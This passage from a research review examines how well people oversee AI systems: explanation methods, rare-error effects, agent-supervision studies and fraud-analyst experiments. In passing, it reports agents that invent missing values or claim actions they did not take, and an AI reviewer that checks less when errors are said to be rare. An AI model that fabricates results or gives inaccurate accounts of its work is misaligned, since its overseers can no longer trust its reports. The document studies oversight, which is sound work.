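Only the group that saw concepts conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user needs to know about the cue in advance, and the concept method in particular can only test for concepts that someone has thought to name.

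The medians also suggest that explanations had some use even without a warning. People with heat maps or concepts rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whereas people with predictions alone rated both the same. For the concept group, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, so the gap stayed the same. This looks more like a shift in response bias than an improvement in sensitivity, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this.

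Their computer tests show why an unsuspected cue is hard to find. If none of the images an engineer inspects has a hospital tag, the explanations don't clearly show that the model relies on tags. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when a model was ignoring it, so an engineer who saw a tagged image might reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on a blurred background, a cue that is itself hard to see.

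Whether participants are warned about a fault affects how well a test predicts oversight. When researchers tell participants what kind of fault to expect, they measure whether participants can confirm a suspicion, but a developer who audits a new model has to form the suspicion first. In the apartment experiments, people with a transparent model corrected its largest mistake better when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout.

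### When errors are rare

Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

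Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations in response bias (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not reliably change (estimated difference 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). People could apparently still tell targets from other images about as well, but needed more evidence before reporting one. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

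People can miss rare cases even when they give each one their full attention. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged one at a time whether white blood cells were cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. A bank that has several officers check the same file may gain little if they all expect the AI to be right.

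Attention still matters in longer tasks. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

How far these results apply to AI oversight depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which constantly reminded them that targets were rare. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and counted more cases as targets when targets became scarce. But the students who missed half of the cancerous cells also had no feedback in the main part of the experiment. They knew the base rate, so expecting targets to be rare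 may be enough to make people miss them. A loan officer who knows that the bank's AI is 95% accurate also expects errors to be rare.

Similarly, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice a problem and intervene effectively as a system becomes more reliable. A short run of good advice might also make people less likely to notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was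 wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the first ten suggestions.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. This finding and the seemingly opposite one above can both be true. Suppose Anna, who caught 84% of faulty recommendations in the balanced test, becomes more reluctant to reject at a bank where 5% are faulty, but only half as reluctant as she ideally should. With her d' of 2, her catch rate would fall to 60%. In 1,000 applications, she would correct 30 faulty recommendations but overturn about 39 sound ones, leaving the bank with about 59 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had used the AI alone.

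### Forecasting from tests with half the answers wrong

A catch rate can fall without oversight getting worse. If missing an error were as bad as overturning a sound recommendation, Anna's ideal cut-off at this bank would catch only 32% of the errors, because catching more would mean overturning too many sound recommendations. If missing an error were 19 times as bad, she should keep the cut-off she used in the test and go on catching 84%. To forecast catch rates, a researcher therefore needs to know the error rate, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how far people adjust to both factors.

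The visual-search results suggest that a balanced test can predict sensitivity better than catch rates. If sensitivity is stable, the test could still rank people or interfaces even though it greatly overestimates how many errors they will catch. The science participants had a d' of about 0.6. If 5% of answers were wrong, and accepting a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a right one, their best policy would be to accept nearly every answer, so their review would add almost nothing.

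Sensitivity may be less stable when checking takes work. Someone can search an X-ray for a weapon just by looking, but someone checking a financial report has to open other documents and may stop doing so if those documents usually confirm the figures. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer of financial briefs. The model caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. When it could choose how much to check, it checked less as the stated error rate fell, and at 2% it checked nothing in about three quarters of cases. The paper says this is not direct evidence about people. But most participants in the study with Theta didn't open a link even though half the answers were wrong, so they would probably check even less if errors were rare.

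If so, a balanced test could rank interfaces wrongly. Source links might do better in the test because enough people use them, then lose that advantage on the job, where hardly anyone does. Researchers could check this by giving people the same interfaces with 50%, 10% and 2% of answers wrong, and measuring both sensitivity and how often people open the sources. The studies of rare targets varied how often targets appeared but used images, while the studies of language-model answers kept the error rate at 50%.

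An organisation can also make the job more like the test. Epping and colleagues studied a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images that needed labels, but varied it in a separate stream of practice images, where people received feedback based on known answers. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed one than when a fifth did. A bank could mix recommendations it knows to be faulty into an officer's queue and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. This would measure her catch rate during ordinary work, but the added faults would make her expect more errors than the AI makes, so she might overturn more sound recommendations.

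## Studies of people supervising working agents

In the error-detection studies, researchers chose what participants would look at. People who supervise an AI agent have to choose for themselves, because one task can involve dozens of web pages, files and commands. The median coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed had 59 actions. A supervisor can read the *agent trace*, the record of steps, actions and commentary that the agent shows its user, or check only the result. Studies of people working with agents show which checks they choose and what those checks miss.

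### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser.

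In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The table counts the attempts that finished on time and without technical failure.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes over four visits | 12 | 10 |

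The agent and the person produced these results together, so each wrong result means the agent made a mistake and the person didn't correct it. The most common problem in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices but didn't get them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default assumptions as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise, so a stricter standard could have produced worse results.

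The one failure with the pizza order happened because a participant trusted the agent's trace. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put all three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

Some participants also had to decide what a correct answer would be. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average, the maximum or only weekend prices. A proxy task with an answer key leaves out this part of oversight.

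### Why a reasonable process was convincing

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They tested three summaries of the trace, with the full trace still available:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
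- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

People judged wrong answers correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart (39%), 12 of 23 with citations (52%) and 15 of 23 with the specification (65%). For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict. Each display had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking could be due to the tasks rather than the displays.

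The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps probably were logical. Looking up the youth price is sensible whether the agent finds the price or makes one up, so a summary that lists only the step looks the same in both cases.

A reasonable process is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that wrong answers tend to come from unreasonable ones:

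odds that the answer is right, given a reasonable process = odds beforehand × P(reasonable process | right answer) / P(reasonable process | wrong answer)

Suppose the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.12, which raises a 50% chance to 53%.

Reviewing the process did help when the agent had left out a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had children. But people also compared the agent's steps with what they would have done, and a match reassured them even if the agent had carried out a step badly. The displays also focused people on the steps the agent had taken, so they could check the pages it had used but not easily tell whether it had overlooked a better source.

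Hiding the process would create other problems. Some participants found the specification hard to follow because it was detached from the sequence of actions. They took about 525 seconds per answer with it, compared with 390 with the other two displays, and returned to the full trace more often.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

The third study tested a new display that linked the specification directly to the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for four. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' g, which is the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

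| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on wrong answers that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time on all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

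The intervals are very wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero. People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the original. The published averages also imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display helped them find errors faster but didn't help them find more. The difference in accuracy came from the right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

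With the new display, low confidence was also no longer a useful sign of which approvals to double-check. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new one, they were about equally confident either way (4.7 and 4.8).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks next to completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. They had written the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task on the web, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. People with less time would probably depend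 more on the display.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors, so the researchers knew what each participant should have found. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two a *silent defect* that passed them.

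The code had to pass checks before participants could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had performed.

| Task | Silent defect | People who fixed it | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
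| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 minutes |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 minutes |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 minutes |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 minutes |
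| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 minutes |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 minutes |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They fixed most of those in the billing task but almost none in the room-booking task, so testing only one of these tasks would have produced a misleading catch rate. The choice of planted errors can therefore affect a catch rate as much as anything about the reviewers or the interface.

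Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 failures occurred:

- In 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.
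- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

In the billing task, a check had to be specific to be useful. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but did not expose the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the example of Person A and Person B, in which knowing the subject helps more with catching errors than knowing the AI.

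### Activity, confidence and final correctness

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the work, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check it, such as inspecting code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they identify and fix the planted defect.

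Counting checks would have been a poor way to measure effective oversight. Participants did at least one extra check in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, yet the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% as their checks became better targeted. The second round was also more like a proxy task, because participants had just learned how their first solutions had done, and one reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" afterwards.

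Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which an employer relying on logs of typing and mouse movements could mistake for idleness. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably predicted who would catch a defect.

Time looks like a better indicator, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. But some of the extra time was spent fixing the defect after catching it. Time is also a weak indicator across different tasks, since the billing task took the least time on average and had the highest success rate.

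Confidence was high whether or not people had caught the defect. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%), and learning their first-round results didn't significantly change their confidence in the second round. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects people caught and 3.5 for those they missed. These ratings were useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people generally rate themselves higher than others do. Participants gave them after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

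Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that activity, confidence and final correctness each fail as a stand-in for effective oversight. Their data directly support this for activity and confidence, but the case against final correctness is more conceptual. When the agent's code is already right, someone who hands it over unread still gets a correct result. The researchers themselves measure effective oversight by final correctness on tasks with a planted defect, so final correctness works as a measure when researchers know there was something to catch.

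On an ordinary job, final correctness mostly reflects how good the agent is. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a supervisor who catches no errors delivers work that is 95% correct, and one who catches half of them without spoiling any correct work delivers 97.5%. Final results still matter most to the employer, but it takes many cases to tell these two supervisors apart by final correctness.

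Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This result is tentative because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks differed.

### Preventing bad actions and catching them

Both studies described so far looked mainly at how people check finished work, but a supervisor can also influence what the agent does. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

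The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected those actions once they could see them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on plans, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening. The two effects combine as follows:

problems left uncorrected = problematic actions × share that people fail to correct

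Suppose an agent takes 40 problematic actions and its user corrects half of them, leaving 20. A strategy that halves the number of problematic actions leaves 10, the same as one that raises the correction rate to 75%. An error-detection test measures only improvements in the correction rate, because the researcher fixes the number of errors in advance. A designer relying on such a test could therefore reject a strategy that works by preventing errors. Letting people edit an agent's plan might prevent errors, but He and colleagues found that it didn't raise success rates overall.

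Participants' comments in the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people needed controls to intervene and also had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgment was needed. The screen layout can make this harder. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites with manipulative designs. Participants saw the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

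In the same study, some participants avoided manipulative designs without explicitly identifying them, so good oversight does not always require spotting the problem. These participants would have failed a test that asked them to point out the manipulation.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

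The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

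Reviewing the result was the kind of oversight they discussed most, and they used four shortcuts to make it manageable. The other studies suggest how each could fail:

- **Treating the plan as an accurate account of the work.** One developer looked at the plan and the end result but didn't care what happened in between. But as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, agents often depart from their plans.
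- **Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct.** One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the automatic checks.
- **Skimming for anything odd.** This can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but the web agent's invented ticket price was easy to miss among reasonable steps.
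- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas.** One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier. The beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* had the lowest success rate.

Developers used these shortcuts more for some kinds of work than for others. One let the agent "run wild" on demo prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Someone who watches the first developer build a prototype might wrongly conclude that this developer can't review code.

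Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) interpret the same interviews more pessimistically, although Passi co-wrote both papers. They warn of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests, and argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight. Deciding between these views would require knowing how many serious errors the shortcuts let through and how much time they save, which the interviews did not measure.

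### Which proxy skills the failures involved

The table compares the failures with the four proxy tasks to show what each task would have tested. It is an interpretation, because the researchers did not classify failures this way.

| Observed failure | Closest proxy skill | What the usual test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an invented ticket price | Error detection | Finding the one bad step in a long trace |
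| Overlooking the assumption about residency | Counterfactual prediction: how would the answer change for a resident? | Noticing that there is an assumption to change |
| Accepting an answer because the process was reasonable | Plan validation, used where error detection was needed | Realising that a good plan can still produce a bad result |
| Running only generic checks on faulty code | Error detection | Choosing a test that could expose the defect |
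| Misreading evidence of a defect | Error detection | Little, if the test supplies the same evidence |
| Assuming that the agent followed its plan | Forward simulation: what will the agent do next? | Predicting a long series of actions instead of one answer |
| Recognising a defect but not fixing it | None | Making the correction |
| Missing an action because the screen changed | None | Dividing attention while the agent works |

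Error detection appears most often, but the usual test of it covers only part of what went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 34 of the 43 failures happened before the participant had produced any evidence that could expose the defect. A test that supplied that evidence and asked whether the code was faulty would have skipped the step where most failures occurred. A better proxy would give people the code and the requirements and have them decide what to test.

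None of these studies gave their participants a separate proxy test, so they can't show whether any proxy score predicts who supervises an agent well. Their samples were also too small to test this. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and with 36 people, about 0.33. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

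Each participant would also need to face more errors. Of the 35 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* with results for both silent defects, the published figures imply that 6 fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, we would expect about 5, 17 and 13. The participants may well have differed in skill, but two defects per person were too few to show it, so even an excellent proxy test would have looked like a weak predictor.

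## Repeat studies with professionals and pooled results

Professionals are hard to recruit, but a few can supply a lot of data if each judges hundreds of cases. Three fraud analysts each judged that many in two experiments on the same job. The experiments led to different conclusions about whether an AI's explanations helped them, and even about whether its risk scores did.

The job was to review purchases at a large online retailer. An AI gives every purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approves those below 500 (82% of the total), declines those above 617 (3%) and sends the rest to analysts, who therefore oversee the AI where it is least certain.

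### The first fraud study

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) gave the analysts past transactions with known outcomes to approve or decline. Half of the transactions were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then the AI's score as well, and finally an explanation of the score too. The explanations came from three common feature-attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and listed the six features that had influenced the score most.

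| What analysts saw | Frauds caught | Good purchases blocked | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 36% | 16% | 62.0% | 60 seconds |
| Details and score | 25% | 20% | 51.0% | 45 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 27% | 10% | 58.6% | 50 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 26% | 13% | 56.5% | 43 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 31% | 12% | 59.7% | 46 seconds |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations improved accuracy over the score alone, though the analysts did best with neither the score nor explanations. None of the improvements was statistically significant. Pooling the results for the three kinds of explanation gives a gain of about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

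The score itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues counted this as significant because they used a looser threshold than usual. They suggest that the score misled analysts because the analysts only reviewed transactions the AI was unsure about.

### The second study and its cost measure

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using transactions they hadn't seen. This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, which is the real rate among those that analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

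Two new conditions served as placebos, like the unrelated heat maps that Colin and colleagues used. The "explanation" listed features picked at random in one condition and irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, in the other.

The researchers also argued that accuracy was the wrong measure, because it ignores the size of a purchase and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. They replaced it with *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, it comes to:

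regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of good purchases blocked) / (4 × value of all good purchases)

The 4 is the purchase itself plus an estimated three times its value in later business from the same customer. Blocking a good purchase has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business, so it costs an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase's value. Approving a fraud costs three times the purchase's value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and may attract more fraud and penalties from card companies.

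Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. Approving everything would cost 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13%. If the analysts catch 48.6% of the frauds and block 18.7% of the good purchases, the rates measured when analysts saw only the transaction details, they lose about $2,300 to fraud and $1,300 to blocked sales, a regret of about 10.5%. The measured regret in that condition was 9.5%, which differs from this estimate because real purchases vary in value and the calculation assumes that senior colleagues get escalated cases right.

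| What analysts saw | Frauds caught | Good purchases blocked | Accuracy | Regret | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 2.8% |
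| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 1.6% |

The score now raised accuracy significantly and made the analysts faster, but it didn't significantly reduce regret. It mainly helped them avoid blocking good purchases, which is the cheaper mistake. Neither explanations nor placebos significantly improved accuracy or regret over the score alone. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so a researcher choosing by accuracy could have picked the most expensive explanation, although the differences in regret could be due to chance.

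SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per transaction and TreeInterpreter by about 14, both significant. These averages include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated transaction, to account for the senior colleague's time. Fewer escalations therefore explain about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. By the same calculation, about 10 seconds of each slowdown came from the analysts taking longer to decide, and the rest came from extra escalations.

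The analysts also became more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the details alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with the score and a real explanation. With placebo explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the available information much lower. They could apparently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but they made about equally good decisions with both.

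### How the fraud rate changes the results

Changing the share of frauds can change some measures a lot even if the analysts behave in exactly the same way. One such measure is *precision*, the share of blocked purchases that really are fraudulent:

precision = (hit rate × fraud rate) / (hit rate × fraud rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fraud rate))

Here a hit is a blocked fraud and a false alarm is a blocked good purchase. The table applies the hit rate (48.6%) and false alarm rate (18.7%) from the details-only condition to 1,000 purchases.

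| | Half fraudulent | 15% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 243 of 500 | 73 of 150 |
| Good purchases blocked | 94 of 500 | 159 of 850 |
| Precision | 72% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 76% |
| Accuracy from approving everything | 50% | 85% |

Precision falls by more than half because there are fewer frauds to catch and more good purchases to block by mistake. Accuracy rises because most purchases are now good, and the analysts approve most good ones. Neither change reflects a difference in skill. In the second study, the measured precision in this condition was 30.7%, close to the calculated figure.

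At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every purchase would be more accurate than the analysts were in any condition, but it would catch no fraud. Blocking purchases saves money even at 31% precision. Using the researchers' costs, blocking a $100 purchase saves $300 if it is fraudulent and loses $80 if it is good, so each block saves about $38 on average. To minimise regret, an analyst should block any purchase with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 50% to maximise accuracy.

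### Why the conclusions differed

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first study. They also state that the first study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but the first study's own tests found no significant gain. The two studies differ less than this suggests on whether explanations improve accuracy over the score alone, because the first found a gain that could have been due to chance and the second found none.

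The new cost measure can't account for the difference, because explanations didn't improve ordinary accuracy in the second study either. The new fraud rate doesn't fully account for it, as the comparison below shows. The middle column shows the accuracy that the first study's shares of frauds caught and good purchases blocked would have produced at a fraud rate of 15%.

| What analysts saw | First study, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second study |
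|---|---|---|
| Details only | 77% | 77% |
| Details and score | 72% | 82% |
| Score and a real explanation | 78% to 80% | 81% to 83% |

The first and second studies differ most in the score-only condition. Analysts with only the score caught 25% of frauds in the first study and 49% in the second, and their d' rose from about 0.2 to 1.2. Explanations looked helpful in the first study largely because analysts did so badly with the score alone. With only the score, analysts in that study also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, though this result comes from a small set of shared transactions.

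Several things could have improved the analysts' use of the score. They had already worked with scores and explanations in the first study, and in the second they could escalate the cases they found hardest. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that people who expect little fraud may judge worse when half of the transactions are fraudulent. Because these conditions all changed at once, the two studies can't show which one mattered.

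The order of the conditions is another problem. Both studies tested details first, then scores, then explanations, so practice could explain some of the improvement with scores in the second study. The placebos came last, and the share of transactions the analysts approved rose from 72% in the first condition to 86% in the last. Catch rates may therefore have been lower with explanations because the analysts were growing more willing to approve transactions, not because of the explanations themselves. Practice is less likely to explain the slowdown, since it usually makes people faster. It also can't easily explain why confidence rose with real explanations and fell again with the placebos that followed.

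Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession, although they were the partner organisation's entire staff for this work. In the 2024 version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues found the same slowdowns after controlling for differences between the analysts. But those controls can't show how other analysts would behave, and these three used explanations differently. One stopped using any that didn't make sense, while another read and double-checked them.

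The study was also too small to measure fraud detection precisely, because only about 75 of the 500 transactions in each condition were frauds. With real explanations, the analysts caught 39% of frauds on average, 10 percentage points less than with the score alone, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The study therefore found no evidence that explanations helped, but they could still have a small benefit or do substantial harm.

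Despite these weaknesses, the two studies show that using the right people and the right task does not guarantee that a result will carry over to the job. In the first study, professionals made their usual decision on real transactions, which meets most of the requirements for application-grounded evaluation. Yet the AI's score lowered their accuracy in that study and raised it in the second, where the setting was more realistic.

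The second study wasn't fully realistic either. One analyst found it much less stressful than reviewing real transactions, and some analysts may have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have on the job. The analysts also received no feedback. At work, they regularly learn about their mistakes and could gradually learn from them which explanations to trust. Evidence on this is limited. The 2025 meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* includes ten studies that gave people feedback during the main task, and only four of those had conditions with AI explanations.

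Researchers have also tried to reproduce the fraud result without analysts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) trained algorithms to detect fraud using the same kinds of information as in the human study and also found no significant difference between the three explanation methods. This is encouraging for inexpensive screening, but it is weak evidence that algorithms can stand in for analysts, because an algorithm that learned nothing from the explanations would have produced the same result.

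### A proxy for matching papers with reviewers

The second study was difficult to organise because the fraud analysts had to take time away from their regular work. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes how some of the same researchers therefore began their next project with a substitute task and substitute users. In the real task, a senior scientist called a meta-reviewer chooses which scientists should review a paper submitted to a conference, helped by software that scores how closely each candidate's publications match the paper.

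*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a substitute task in which 271 online workers had to identify which of three news articles a short summary came from. (This is a different group from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, who studied people's use of sources.) Participants saw an AI's score for how well each article matched the summary, and had up to three minutes for each of 16 questions. On the 12 hard questions, the articles covered similar events and the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

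One group saw only the scores. The other groups also saw highlighted passages, chosen by one of four methods. The table gives results on the hard questions for three of these methods.

| Highlighted passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Words that influenced the AI's score (SHAP) | 35.2% |
| Sentences that summarise the article | 36.7% |
| Sentences similar in meaning to the given summary | 58.6% |

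All three differences from the group without highlights were statistically significant. Participants who saw similar sentences were also about 20% faster. Yet most people in every group said the highlights were helpful, including those whose accuracy the highlights had reduced.

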